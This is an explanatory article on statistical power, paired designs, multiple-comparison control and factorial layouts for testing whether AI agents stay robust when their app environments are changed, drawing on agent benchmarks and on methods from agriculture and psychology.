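# Statistical Power and Multiple-Comparison Control in Robustness Tests of AI Agents

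## What is measured when an agent is tested in changed environments

A robustness test of an AI agent measures whether the agent still does its job after testers change its environment, such as the data it finds, the screen layout, the tools it can call, or the wording of its instructions. The test usually produces several success rates, one for each change. These rates depend partly on chance, because an agent may fail a task it completed earlier, and a different choice of tasks would have given a different score. A small test can therefore miss a real difference between two agents, which is a problem of low statistical power. A test with many changes is likely to show a few differences that are due only to chance, which is the multiple-comparisons problem.

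### Agents, tasks and automatic checks

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act in an environment over many steps. This software, called scaffolding or a harness, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's mouse and keyboard, and feeds the results back to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this allows agents to pursue goals with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed. Testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a better score can come from either.

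A task is one goal with a check for success, and a rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task in one condition. The check must be based on what happened, regardless of what the agent claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the attempt succeeds only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A payment in a phone app works the same way. One task in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) is to send a given amount to a given person, such as $50 to Alice. The agent sees a screenshot, taps or types, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it stops. A program then compares the app's database before and after, looking for the new payment. The rollout passes or fails, with no partial credit.

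Such a check is quick and gives the same result every time, but it only catches errors its author anticipated. A write-up of a talk by D'Oro, AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), includes a short illustrative program that passes a rollout if any new payment has the right amount, the right recipient and the status "completed". An agent that made the correct payment and then also paid a stranger would pass. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents, catches such errors by comparing the phone's entire state before and after the task and flagging every change outside the expected outcome as a side effect. Checks can also fail an agent that found a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better. More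 rollouts make the measured success rate more precise, but they don't correct for a check that measures the wrong thing.

### Changing the environment while the task stays solvable

If the environment starts out the same every time, an agent can succeed from memory alone. D'Oro and colleagues showed this with OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They recorded a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1%, while the model scored 70.6%. A high score in a fixed environment therefore doesn't show that an agent can adapt.

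The clean condition is the unchanged environment, which serves as the baseline. A variant is one specified change to it that leaves the task's goal intact and reachable. D'Oro and colleagues, who built a benchmark of phone apps called DigiWorld, vary four things for the payment task. The last column gives a condition that each change must meet.

| What changes | For example | What must still hold |
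|---|---|---|
| Amount | $50 or $200 | The balance covers the payment |
| Stored contacts | 3 contacts or 50 | The recipient is among them |
| Visual theme | Light or dark | The buttons stay legible |
| Starting screen | Home screen or settings page | A route leads from there to the payment screen |

Automatic checks can enforce much of this before any agent runs. D'Oro and colleagues discard combinations in which the balance is too small. They also discard those in which the task is already complete at the start, because an agent that did nothing would pass.

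A variant that can be applied in the same form to every task in an app, such as a dark theme, is a shared variant. A variant made anew for each task is task-specific. A new contact list is usually task-specific because it needs some thought for each task. Changing the amount is a borderline case because it also changes the instruction and the check. Strictly speaking, this gives the agent a new goal of the same kind, though D'Oro and colleagues still count it as a change of environment. Variants that share a kind of change, such as all colour themes, form a variant type. The whole set under test is the perturbation grid, and it grows fast. Two amounts, two contact lists, two themes and two starting screens make 16 combinations, including the clean condition.

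The task must stay solvable when the environment changes, because failure at an impossible task is no evidence about the agent. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) kept the instruction and the condition for success fixed and swapped the app, so that an agent had to set the same alarm in an unfamiliar clock app, for instance. It included a pairing of task and app only if a person could finish the task using the same six basic actions that the agent had, such as tapping, swiping and typing. Eleven agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and on 27.3% in the new ones. The difference of 11.4 percentage points is a robustness drop, which is the clean success rate minus the success rate under variants. Part of the drop may come from apps that are more awkward for anybody, since a person's being able to finish a task doesn't show that it is as easy as before.

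If every agent fails every time under some variant, the first thing to check is whether the variant itself is broken. Anthropic makes this point about tasks, saying that when a leading model never succeeds in many attempts, the task is usually broken.

### An invented example: agents A and B

Suppose a developer has an agent, A, and trains a successor, B, to be more robust. (This example and all its scores are invented.) Both agents attempt the same 50 tasks under 12 shared variants, such as a dark theme or a different starting screen, with one rollout for each task under each variant. Each agent therefore has 50 × 12 = 600 rollouts, plus clean runs of the same 50 tasks. A cell is one agent's results under one variant, scored over all tasks, so each agent has 12 cells of 50 rollouts.

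The developer hopes to announce a robustness gain, meaning an improvement of B over A under variants. The improvement can be a higher success rate or a smaller drop from the clean condition, and one can occur without the other. If B's success rate is ten points higher than A's in every condition, including the clean one, B succeeds more often under variants but its drop is the same size as A's.

The 600 rollouts are not 600 separate pieces of evidence, because they reuse the same 50 tasks and 12 variants.

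### Where luck enters the score

Suppose agent B passes 70% of its rollouts and agent A passes 60%. Better training could explain the ten-point difference, but so could chance, which can affect the results at several stages.

The agents themselves also vary between attempts, because models usually choose their output with some randomness, so the same screen can lead to different taps. D'Oro and colleagues distinguish this randomness from variation in the environment. The first relates to how reliably an agent solves one particular problem, and the second to how well it copes across problems. A hundred rollouts from one fixed starting screen would show how reliably the agent solves that problem, but not how well it handles others.

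The choice of tasks also matters, because an agent may succeed nine times out of ten on one task and half the time on another. A different fifty tasks could have favoured A. Variants differ too, perhaps by a lot, so an average over 12 variants depends on which 12 the developer picked. In the app-swapping test by Tran and colleagues, the standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of an agent's success rates across the new apps was typically 20 to 37 points, though part of this may arise because different kinds of app come with different tasks.

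The trickiest source of variation is a variant that hurts only some tasks, which statisticians call an interaction between task and variant. A dark theme, for example, may have no effect on making a payment but cause failures on a task that depends on reading a grey label. Tran and colleagues compared 50 task templates in five categories of app and found that success was higher in the original app for 39 of them, lower for 10 and equal for one, so the average drop hides tasks that were easier in the new apps. In the invented example, a variant could lower a cell from 70% to 60% by making five tasks impossible or by making all fifty slightly less reliable. These two problems need different repairs, but with one rollout per task and variant, the developer cannot directly tell which happened, because a single failure looks the same whether the agent was unlucky or the variant made the task impossible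 for it.

A variance component is the part of the total noise that comes from one source. Keeping the components separate is useful because extra effort reduces them unequally. More rollouts of the same tasks under the same variants average out only the agent's own randomness. Crop scientists have known the equivalent for a century. They compare plant varieties on many farms over several seasons, and the ranking of the varieties can change from farm to farm. Piepho (2026), in *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field Experiments*, revisits the statistician Ronald Fisher's advice that the precision of the overall comparison depends mainly on the number of sites and less on the precision of the trial at each site, especially where varieties respond very differently to different sites. If environment variants are treated like farms, this suggests that the developer would often learn more from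 new variants than from repeating the old ones.

Whether that follows depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the claim is only about these 12 variants, they are fixed variants, and the choice of variants adds no uncertainty. If they stand for a wider population of changes that users might meet, they are random variants, and the choice adds its own uncertainty. Piepho notes that Fisher treated farms as random because the trials were meant to predict results on other farms.

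### Errors, power and the size of a test

A smaller example is enough to introduce the statistical terms. Each agent has one cell of 50 tasks, with one rollout per task. Agent A passes 30 tasks (60%) and agent B passes 35 (70%).

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the average score over endless repetitions of the test. For a score of 60% on 50 tasks, it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or about 7 points. For the gap between the two agents, it is about 9.5 points, so the observed gap of 10 points is barely larger than its standard error.

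A confidence interval expresses this as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole test, would produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Here the interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about 9 points in A's favour to about 29 points in B's, so the data are consistent with B being anywhere from slightly worse than A to far better.

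The significance level is the risk a developer accepts of a false positive, which means announcing a difference where none exists. By convention, it is often set at 5%. Two agents with the same true success rate of 65% would still differ by five or more tasks in about a third of such tests, far more often than 5%. A gap would have to reach about 19 percentage points to count as significant here.

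Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose B's true success rate is 70% and the other agent's is 60%. A test with 50 tasks would find a significant difference only about 18% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a chosen power, here 80%. For a 50-task test against an agent at 60%, it is about 25 points, so B would need a true success rate of about 85%. These calculations treat the two sets of results as independent, but both agents face the same tasks, and comparing them task by task usually gives somewhat more power. The 25-point figure is consistent with Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Anthropic expects mature agents to need larger tests.

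When a test has low power, readers may wrongly conclude that A and B are equally good because the difference between them was not significant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) warns against this mistake and against the opposite one of assuming that a significant difference matters, since with enough data even a difference too small to matter becomes significant. The paper recommends reporting intervals instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

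Comparing A with B separately under each of the 12 variants in the full grid creates 12 chances of a false finding. A test family is the set of statistical tests over which a developer counts false findings together, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in that family. The false discovery rate, a more lenient measure, is the expected share of false findings among all declared findings. A developer who holds it at 10% accepts that, on average, a tenth of the announced differences may be spurious. Chance also distorts the scores of the best and worst cells, an effect called the selection bias of the extreme. The lowest of 12 scores is low partly because the variant is hard and partly because the rollouts in that cell happened to go badly, so a repeat would tend to give a less extreme score.

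### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods began in agriculture. Fisher, who joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in England in 1919, explained in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) how to make field trials more precise and obtain a valid estimate of their error. He considered a manured plot that yields 10% more than its unmanured neighbour. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, it would take some 500 years of harvests to establish by counting alone which differences arise by chance one time in twenty, so Fisher repeated each treatment on several plots and assigned the plots at random. Psychology and education later adopted his principles, which became well established in North American psychology in the 1940s, according to *Making Psychology “Count”*. Much later, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, in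 which neural networks learn by trial and error, also had trouble separating real differences from chance. They commonly compared learning algorithms using only 3 to 10 training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of those runs to see how much scores would vary between papers with few runs. The scores varied so much that one algorithm, DER, may be better than another, OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. The usual summary score, the median over games, needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. That figure does not apply directly to tests of agents, because each of those runs was a complete new training, while a rollout is a new attempt by an already trained agent.

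## Stating the robustness claim precisely

"B is more robust than A" can mean that B succeeds more often under variants, that its performance drops less when the environment changes, or that its worst results are better. The same scores can support one of these claims and contradict another, so the developer has to choose a measure. The developer also has to decide whether the claim covers only the 12 variants in the test or also other changes that users might encounter.

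### Five measures of robustness

The table below shows a smaller version of the invented example, with two tasks, three variants and new scores. The scores are true success rates, which a tester could learn only from infinitely many rollouts, so they contain no sampling error.

| Agent and task | Clean | Dark theme | New starting screen | Larger text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, payment | 60% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
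| A, alarm | 60% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| A, average | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B, payment | 90% | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| B, alarm | 90% | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| B, average | 90% | 90% | 75% | 30% |

Let c be an agent's clean success rate, p(t, v) its success rate on task t under variant v, and m the average of p(t, v) over all tasks and variants.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
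| Average success under variants | m | 40% | 65% | B |
| Drop from clean | c − m | 20 points | 25 points | A |
| Relative drop | (c − m) / c | 33% | 28% | B |
| Worst variant | lowest, over variants, of the task average of p(t, v) | 40% | 30% | A |
| Average task-worst | average, over tasks, of the lowest p(t, v) | 20% | 30% | B |

Someone choosing an agent will mostly care about the first row, because it gives the share of jobs completed. The drop compares each agent with itself, which removes any lead B already had in the clean condition. A has the smaller drop, partly because its clean success rate was lower. The relative drop allows for this by dividing the drop by the clean success rate, and on that measure B again does better.

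The last two rows differ in whether averaging or taking the lowest score comes first. A has no disastrous variant, because the dark theme hurts only its payments and the new starting screen hurts only its alarms, but each task has a variant under which A fails four times in five. B handles the dark theme well but fails badly on both tasks when the text is larger. The worst variant matters to a user who keeps one setting, such as someone with poor eyesight who always uses larger text. The average task-worst is more relevant if conditions keep changing and every task has to work under all of them.

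Both worst-case measures depend on how many variants the developer tries. An extra variant can lower them but never raise them, so a worst score from 12 variants isn't comparable with one from 30. Noise also pulls the lowest measured score below its true value. The average task-worst is especially strict with one rollout per task and variant, because it then equals the share of tasks the agent passed under every variant. An agent with a 95% chance of success in each of 12 variants would pass all 12 only about 54% of the time.

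### Why a smaller drop takes more rollouts to show

To show that B has a smaller drop than A, the developer needs four success rates. B's advantage is

[c(A) − m(A)] − [c(B) − m(B)] = [m(B) − m(A)] − [c(B) − c(A)],

which is a difference of two differences. The right-hand side is B's lead under variants minus its lead in the clean condition.

Suppose each of the four rates is estimated from n independent rollouts, and a single rollout has variance σ². Each estimated rate then has variance σ²/n. Variances add even when the rates are subtracted, so a comparison of two groups has variance 2σ²/n, and the difference of differences has variance 4σ²/n. The difference of differences also divides the rollouts among four groups instead of two. With N rollouts in total, the two variances are therefore 4σ²/N and 16σ²/N, so the developer needs four times as many rollouts to estimate the difference of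 differences with the same precision.

For success rates near 50%, σ² is about 0.25. If the developer uses 400 rollouts to compare A and B under variants, 200 for each agent, the standard error of the gap is 5 percentage points. If they instead split the 400 across four groups of 100 to compare the agents' drops in success rate, the standard error is 10 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 1,600 rollouts.

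The factor of four holds only for equal, independent groups. In the full invented example, both agents attempt the same tasks in every condition, so some of the noise from task difficulty cancels. The groups are also far from equal, with 600 rollouts per agent under variants but only 50 in the clean condition if the developer runs each clean task once. If we treat these rollouts as independent, the gap in average success has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap in drops has one of about 10 points. Nearly all of the extra noise comes from the clean runs, so a developer who wants to make a claim about drops should repeat those before adding rollouts elsewhere.

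### Percentage points or log-odds

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, which distorts comparisons of drops. An agent that never succeeds has a drop of zero, so it counts as perfectly robust by that measure (a floor effect). A ceiling effect occurs when the tasks are so easy, or the variants so mild, that both agents pass nearly everything and B has no room to show an improvement.

The same loss in percentage points can mean different things at different baseline success rates. Suppose a variant lowers agent A's success rate from 50% to 40% and agent B's from 95% to 88%. B is more robust by points lost, 7 against A's 10. A is more robust by the relative increase in failures, because its failure rate rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60%, while B's more than doubles, from 5% to 12%.

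Statisticians often compare such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. This scale stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. A's log-odds fall by 0.41, from 0 to −0.41, and B's fall by 0.95, from 2.94 to 1.99. B now has the larger drop, which reverses the conclusion.

Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more jobs will fail, which is usually what matters to a user. Log-odds are more useful for asking whether training made the agent less sensitive to change. If a variant cuts every agent's odds of success by a third, an agent at 50% falls to 40%, while an agent at 95% falls only to about 93%. The stronger agent loses far fewer points, although the variant affected both equally on the log-odds scale. A developer who reports percentage points could therefore mistake a general improvement for successful robustness training.

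Log-odds have practical drawbacks too. They are infinite for a cell in which the agent passed all 50 tasks or none. The log-odds of the average success rate also differ from the average of each task's log-odds, so the developer has to say which one the claim is about.

The choice of scale makes no difference if B starts no higher than A in the clean condition and finishes higher under variants, because B then has the smaller drop on any scale that preserves the order of success rates. For example, A might fall from 80% to 60% while B falls from 78% to 70%. This pattern is the most convincing evidence that B is more robust in its own right, because a general improvement cannot explain it. If B starts and finishes higher, the claim depends on the scale, and the developer should choose one before seeing the scores.

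### The clamped ratio

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to measure reliability separately from capability. Their robustness score is

min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1).

They compute the ratio separately for tool failures, for changes to data formats and tool interfaces, and for reworded instructions, and then average the three. The ratio is one minus the relative drop. Taking the minimum caps it at 1, even if an agent does better under perturbation than in the clean condition. All scores then lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to combine with other measures of reliability.

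The clamp introduces a bias, however. Consider a perfectly robust agent, whose true success rate is the same in both conditions. Its measured ratio will scatter around 1 with some standard error s. If the scatter is roughly normal (bell-shaped), half of all tests give a ratio below 1, on average by about 0.8s. The other half give a ratio above 1, which the clamp cuts to exactly 1. The low results are no longer balanced by high ones, and the average score is about 1 − 0.4s. (The exact factor is 1/√(2π), or 0.399.)

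If a test has 50 clean rollouts and 50 rollouts under one variant, all independent, an agent with a true success rate of 60% in both conditions has an s of about 0.16. Its average score is about 0.94, so it appears to lose about 6% of its successes when it loses none. An agent with a true success rate of 90% in both conditions has an s of about 0.07 and an average score of about 0.97. Both agents are perfectly robust to the variant, but the more capable one scores higher on average. The clamp therefore brings back some of the dependence on capability that the ratio was meant to remove.

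More rollouts reduce the bias, since quadrupling their number halves s. Averaging clamped ratios from many variants doesn't help, because clamping has already cut off the upper half of each ratio's distribution. Averaging the success rates first and then forming one ratio works better. The bias is also smaller when the true ratio is well below 1. At a true ratio of 0.8 with s at 0.1, few results reach the clamp and the bias is less than 0.001.

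Clamping the ratio at 1 also hides real improvements, however many rollouts are run. If larger text helps an agent read the screen and raises its success rate from 60% to 66%, the true ratio is 1.1 but the score is 1. Tran and colleagues found such improvements in their app-swapping test. A developer who cares only about losses and doesn't want an easy variant to offset a harmful one has a reason to clamp. That reason is weaker when most agents already score near the maximum, as Rabanser and colleagues found for tool failures and environment changes, because the clamp then hides much of what could distinguish them. They describe their way of separating reliability from capability as a subjective choice among several. A developer who prefers the ratio can report it unclamped, with an interval that may extend past 1.

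### These 12 variants, or variants in general

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar problem, with words in place of variants. In a typical experiment, people responded to some nouns and some verbs, and the researcher concluded that people respond faster to nouns. The analysis treated the participants as a sample from a wider population, but it treated the words as if no others existed. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument that words have idiosyncrasies just as participants do, and that the analysis has to account for both.

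*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the choice with two titles for the same imaginary brain-scanning paper. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; in the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would want the second title, but an analysis that ignores variation between words supports only the first. For the agents, the equivalent titles are "B beats A under these 12 variants" and "B beats A when the environment changes".

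The confidence interval can be much wider for variants in general than for the variants tested. In the full invented example, B passes 70% of its 600 rollouts under variants and A passes 60% of its 600. If the rollouts are independent and we ignore uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the ten-point gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points, which is good evidence that B does better under these 12 variants. But suppose B's true gain varies across variants with a standard deviation of 20 points. The choice of 12 then adds a standard error of 20/√12, or about 5.8 points, which brings the combined standard error to about 6.4 points. The interval for variants in general runs from about −3 to 23 points, or slightly wider because 12 is a small sample, so the same data don't establish that B would do better under new variants.

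If the average gain over the whole population of variants were zero, a developer who used the smaller standard error would find a significant difference in about 40% of tests instead of 5%. More rollouts under the same variants raise this rate, because they shrink the 2.7 points but not the 5.8. Westfall and colleagues report that ignoring variation between stimuli often pushes the false-positive rate above 50% under realistic conditions. They also note that the problem disappears if every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli, which suggests that task-specific variants would control false positives better than shared ones.

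The variation that matters here is how much B's gain differs between variants. Both agents face the same variants, so difficulty that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison. Barr and colleagues make the same point with an invented test of two cat-food recipes on seven cats. Some cats eat more than others whatever the recipe, which does little harm to the comparison. But cats may also differ in which recipe they prefer, and seven is a small sample for judging what cats in general prefer. An analysis that allows for differences in appetite but not in preference can produce far too many false positives. Likewise, the analysis of the agents must allow B's gain, as well as the difficulty, to differ between variants.

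### The replies to Clark

In response to Clark's argument, psychologists began to run two tests. F1 averages over words and treats participants as random, while F2 averages over participants and treats words as random. If both were significant, they took the result to hold for new people and new words. But each test ignores the variation that the other captures. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* calls the procedure unfounded and notes that Clark never recommended it. He had proposed a combined statistic, min-F′, which equals F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2). If F1 and F2 are both 5, each may be just significant, but min-F′ is 2.5 and would not be.

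Other researchers objected that Clark's remedy, min-F′, was too strict. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* supported Clark in extreme cases, where F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at no less than ten times the intended rate. But min-F′ was very conservative when the words differed little, so it would miss real effects. Barr and colleagues found that mixed-effects models, which estimate variation across participants and words together, avoid much of this trade-off if they let the effect itself vary across both wherever the design permits.

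*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* also argues that many experiments don't need a separate analysis of the words, because careful design can control for some of the differences between them. If the same word appears in both conditions for different people, its general difficulty cancels, just as a variant's difficulty cancels when both agents face it. Clark's point still applies, since the effect may differ from word to word. Even if the words are carefully restricted, the claim is still limited to the kind of words tested. Similarly, if all 12 variants are colour themes, even a perfect analysis can't show how the agents would handle new starting screens.

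A claim about these 12 variants is enough if they are all the cases that matter, for instance because the app offers exactly 12 themes or a customer's contract lists 12 configurations. It is also enough for a pre-release check of whether the new agent breaks anything on a known list. The announcement should then name the list. A developer who says "more robust" without qualification is making a claim about changes that nobody tested, and has to treat the variants as random. The same distinction applies to the 50 tasks, and most readers will assume that the claim extends beyond those too. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists rarely make this extension properly, because they treat participants as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them.

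Treating variants as random assumes that the 12 were sampled from some population, but a developer who thinks them up hasn't sampled from anything, and may have picked the changes that came to mind most easily or those that B's training covered. The wider interval still reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow one, but it covers only the sort of variants this developer would think up. Using a program to generate variants from a written list of options makes the population explicit, though it may still be narrower than the range users will encounter.

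### What to write down before the first rollout

With five measures and two scales, a developer who chooses among them after seeing the scores can usually find a combination on which B is more robust. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 23% of the time. These measures overlap, so the true rate is lower, but still above 5%. Barr and colleagues open their paper with the statistician John Tukey's 1980 advice that most confirmatory studies have no real alternative to a single main question, fixed by the design, data collection, monitoring and analysis together.

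For A and B, a dated file with four entries would be enough. The developer should write it before running either agent on the test variants.

- **Measure.** Average success under variants, in percentage points, with equal weight for every task and every variant. The developer will report the clean scores alongside it, so that readers can see whether B improved everywhere.
- **Population of variants.** All combinations that a named program can generate from a fixed list of themes, text sizes, starting screens and contact lists. The program draws 12 at random, after excluding any that the developer used to train B. The file also gives the rule for discarding a broken variant, since a developer who has seen the scores may be quicker to find faults in the variants that B failed.
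- **Smallest gain that matters.** Five points, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the cost of replacing A. This figure should come from the decision at stake. The gain that the developer hopes for is a different number, and usually a larger one.
- **Primary test.** One two-sided test, at the 5% level, of whether B's average success under variants differs from A's, with both tasks and variants treated as random. The drops, the worst variant and the 12 separate comparisons are secondary, and the developer will label them so. If the plan has to change after the runs begin, the developer will report the original analysis as well as the new one.

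## Choosing the variants and laying out the runs

The developer's plan lists four factors that a program can change: the theme, the text size, the starting screen and the contact list. If each has two settings, the grid has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, including the clean condition (light theme, normal text, home screen, 3 contacts). Running only some of the 16 saves money, but the choice of conditions determines which effects the developer can find.

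Suppose an agent has a fault that appears only when the dark theme and large text are combined. The dark theme uses a wider font, which at the larger size pushes a button off the screen, and the agent doesn't always scroll to it. Its success rate is 60% in the four conditions with both changes and 80% in the other twelve. The table shows what five layouts would reveal with 50 tasks per condition and one rollout per task. The percentages are true success rates, so measured scores would vary around them.

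| Layout | Conditions | Rollouts per agent | What the developer would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 5 | 250 | 80% everywhere |
| Full factorial | 16 | 800 | 60% in exactly the four faulty conditions |
| Half-fraction | 8 | 400 | 60% in two conditions, with more than one explanation |
| Covering array for pairs | 5 | 250 | 60% in two conditions |
| Random sample | 5 | 250 | At least one condition at 60%, in 82% of samples |

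### From single changes to the full grid

Changing one factor at a time requires the clean condition and four variants with a single change each, so any drop is easy to explain. But no condition combines the dark theme with large text, so if they hurt the agent only in combination, the developer would conclude that neither matters. All four drops are also measured against the same clean runs, so every variant looks harmful if the agent was lucky in those.

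In a full factorial, the developer runs all 16 conditions and uses every rollout to estimate every effect. To measure the dark theme's effect, the developer compares the eight dark conditions with the eight light ones. Each dark condition has a light counterpart that differs only in theme. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* illustrates the three-factor case with a cube whose eight corners are the conditions. Each of the 12 edges connects two conditions that differ in one factor, which gives four comparisons per factor, each at a different combination of settings for the other two.

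This reuse makes the estimates more precise. If we treat rollouts as independent and assume success rates near 50%, 800 rollouts in the full factorial give the theme effect a standard error of about 3.5 points. Spreading the same 800 evenly over the five one-at-a-time conditions gives about 5.6 points. With the full factorial, we can also estimate interactions, such as the drop in success rate from the dark theme with large text minus the drop with normal text. The standard error is larger for this difference of differences, about 7 points.

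Averages from a full factorial can still mislead. In the example, the dark theme lowers the success rate by 10 points on average, but the drop is 20 points with large text and zero with normal text. The layout also gives all 16 conditions equal weight, which puts the agent's overall success rate at 75%. If only one user in 20 combines the dark theme with large text, the rate in practice is 79%. The number of rollouts also grows quickly as settings are added. Ten settings for each factor would make 10,000 conditions and 500,000 rollouts per agent.

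### Running half of the grid

A fractional factorial runs a selected part of the grid, and the selection needs care. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example with four runs of a chemical process. The temperature is 250° whenever the catalyst is at 1.0% and 200° whenever it is at 1.5%, so nobody can tell which of the two affected the yield. Using large text in every dark condition and in no light one would be the same mistake here.

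A good half-fraction of the 16 conditions looks like this:

| Condition | Theme | Text | Starting screen | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | Light | Normal | Home | 3 |
| 2 | Dark | Normal | Home | 50 |
| 3 | Light | Large | Home | 50 |
| 4 | Dark | Large | Home | 3 |
| 5 | Light | Normal | Settings | 50 |
| 6 | Dark | Normal | Settings | 3 |
| 7 | Light | Large | Settings | 3 |
| 8 | Dark | Large | Settings | 50 |

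The first three factors run through all eight combinations of their settings. With −1 for a clean setting and +1 for a changed one, the fourth factor, the contact list, takes the product of the other three, so each condition has an even number of changes. Every factor is changed in four conditions and clean in the other four, and any two factors take each of their four combinations of settings in two conditions.

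The saving has a price, which the US standards institute NIST sets out for this same design. The eight conditions cannot separate these pairs of interactions:

- theme with text size, and starting screen with contact list;
- theme with starting screen, and text size with contact list;
- theme with contact list, and text size with starting screen.

The first line holds because the theme and text size are both changed or both clean in conditions 1, 4, 5 and 8, and so are the starting screen and contact list. Each factor's effect is also mixed with the three-way interaction of the other three, and the four-way interaction cannot be estimated. Course notes by Maghsoodloo recommend giving up the highest-order interaction because the effects of single factors and pairs are the most important to keep.

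In the running example, conditions 4 and 8 score 60% and the rest score 80%. The true fault would produce these scores, but so would a combination of three separate effects. The dark theme and large text would each lower the score by 10 points, and the agent would score 10 points lower when the starting screen and contact list are both changed or both clean than when only one is changed. This second explanation is contrived, and most developers would rightly choose the first. The choice is harder when there are several real effects and the scores are noisy.

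Running the other eight conditions would settle it by completing the full grid, but NIST describes a follow-up that needs only four more. The developer reruns the four light-theme conditions with the dark theme. The resulting 12 conditions separate every interaction that involves the theme from every other two-way interaction. The analysis should include a term for the batch, in case something else changed between the original runs and the new ones.

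### Covering every pair, or sampling at random

A covering array includes every pair of settings from different factors at least once, in as few conditions as possible. For this grid, five are enough if they are the clean condition and the four conditions in which three factors change and one stays clean. Changing one factor at a time also takes five conditions, but it never combines the dark theme with large text, which two of the covering array's conditions do. The advantage is greater for larger grids. With four factors of ten settings each, 100 conditions can cover every pair, while the full grid has 10,000.

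Covering arrays come from testing ordinary software, where a bug usually appears every time certain settings are combined. Agents are less predictable, so detecting a pair of settings that lowers success by 20 points takes many rollouts. Covering arrays are also better for finding faults than for measuring them. The average over the five conditions is 72%, against 75% for the whole grid, because the array contains the faulty pair more often than the grid does. A fault that requires three particular settings may not appear at all. A developer who finds a bad condition should follow up with runs that change only the suspected pair.

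If the grid is too large to run, the developer can draw conditions at random. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the grid average, even when factors interact. This is the layout that fits a claim about variants in general. D'Oro and colleagues used it for DigiWorld, their benchmark of phone apps. They ran 20 rollouts for each of 387 task templates, or 7,740 per model, which takes a few hours on parallel machines.

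Random sampling often misses rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of configurations, 12 random variants miss it 89% of the time, so the lowest of 12 scores doesn't reliably show the lowest score in the grid. Learning which factor caused a drop also requires a more structured design. D'Oro and colleagues compared matched configurations that differed in a single factor. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average absolute change in success rate was about 19 points when the task's details changed, 17 for the stored data, 16 for the theme and 14 for the starting screen. Some of this change is due to chance, because two noisy scores can differ even when the factor has no effect.

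### Giving both agents the same conditions

Whichever layout the developer chooses, agents A and B should attempt the same tasks under the same variants. The difficulty they share then cancels, and the formula for the variance of a difference shows how much this saves. For any two scores,

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If each agent's scores have variance s² across tasks, and the two agents' scores have correlation r, the difference between their scores on a task has variance 2s²(1 − r). The average difference over T tasks has variance 2s²(1 − r)/T. If each agent had its own random set of T tasks, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 2s²/T. Running both agents on the same tasks therefore reduces the variance by a fraction r.

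Suppose that, under one variant, both agents succeed 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half. With one rollout per task, s² is 0.24 and r is 0.375. On 50 tasks, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 9.8 points to 7.7. Matching that precision without pairing would take 80 tasks per agent. Pairing helps more when the developer repeats each task, because averaging the rollouts reduces the agents' own randomness, so shared difficulty explains more of the variation in scores. With five rollouts per task, r rises to 0.75 and pairing halves the standard error, from 6.9 points to 3.5.

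Pairing gives this benefit only if the analysis uses the differences between matched scores. A developer who runs matched tasks but treats the two sets of scores as independent will usually report an interval that is too wide. Pairing cannot remove the variation in B's gain from one variant to the next.

### Shared variants and task-specific variants

Shared variants give a crossed design, in which every task is run with every variant, while task-specific variants give a nested design, in which each variant belongs to one task. In both designs, every agent runs the same combinations of task and variant, so the agents' results can be paired.

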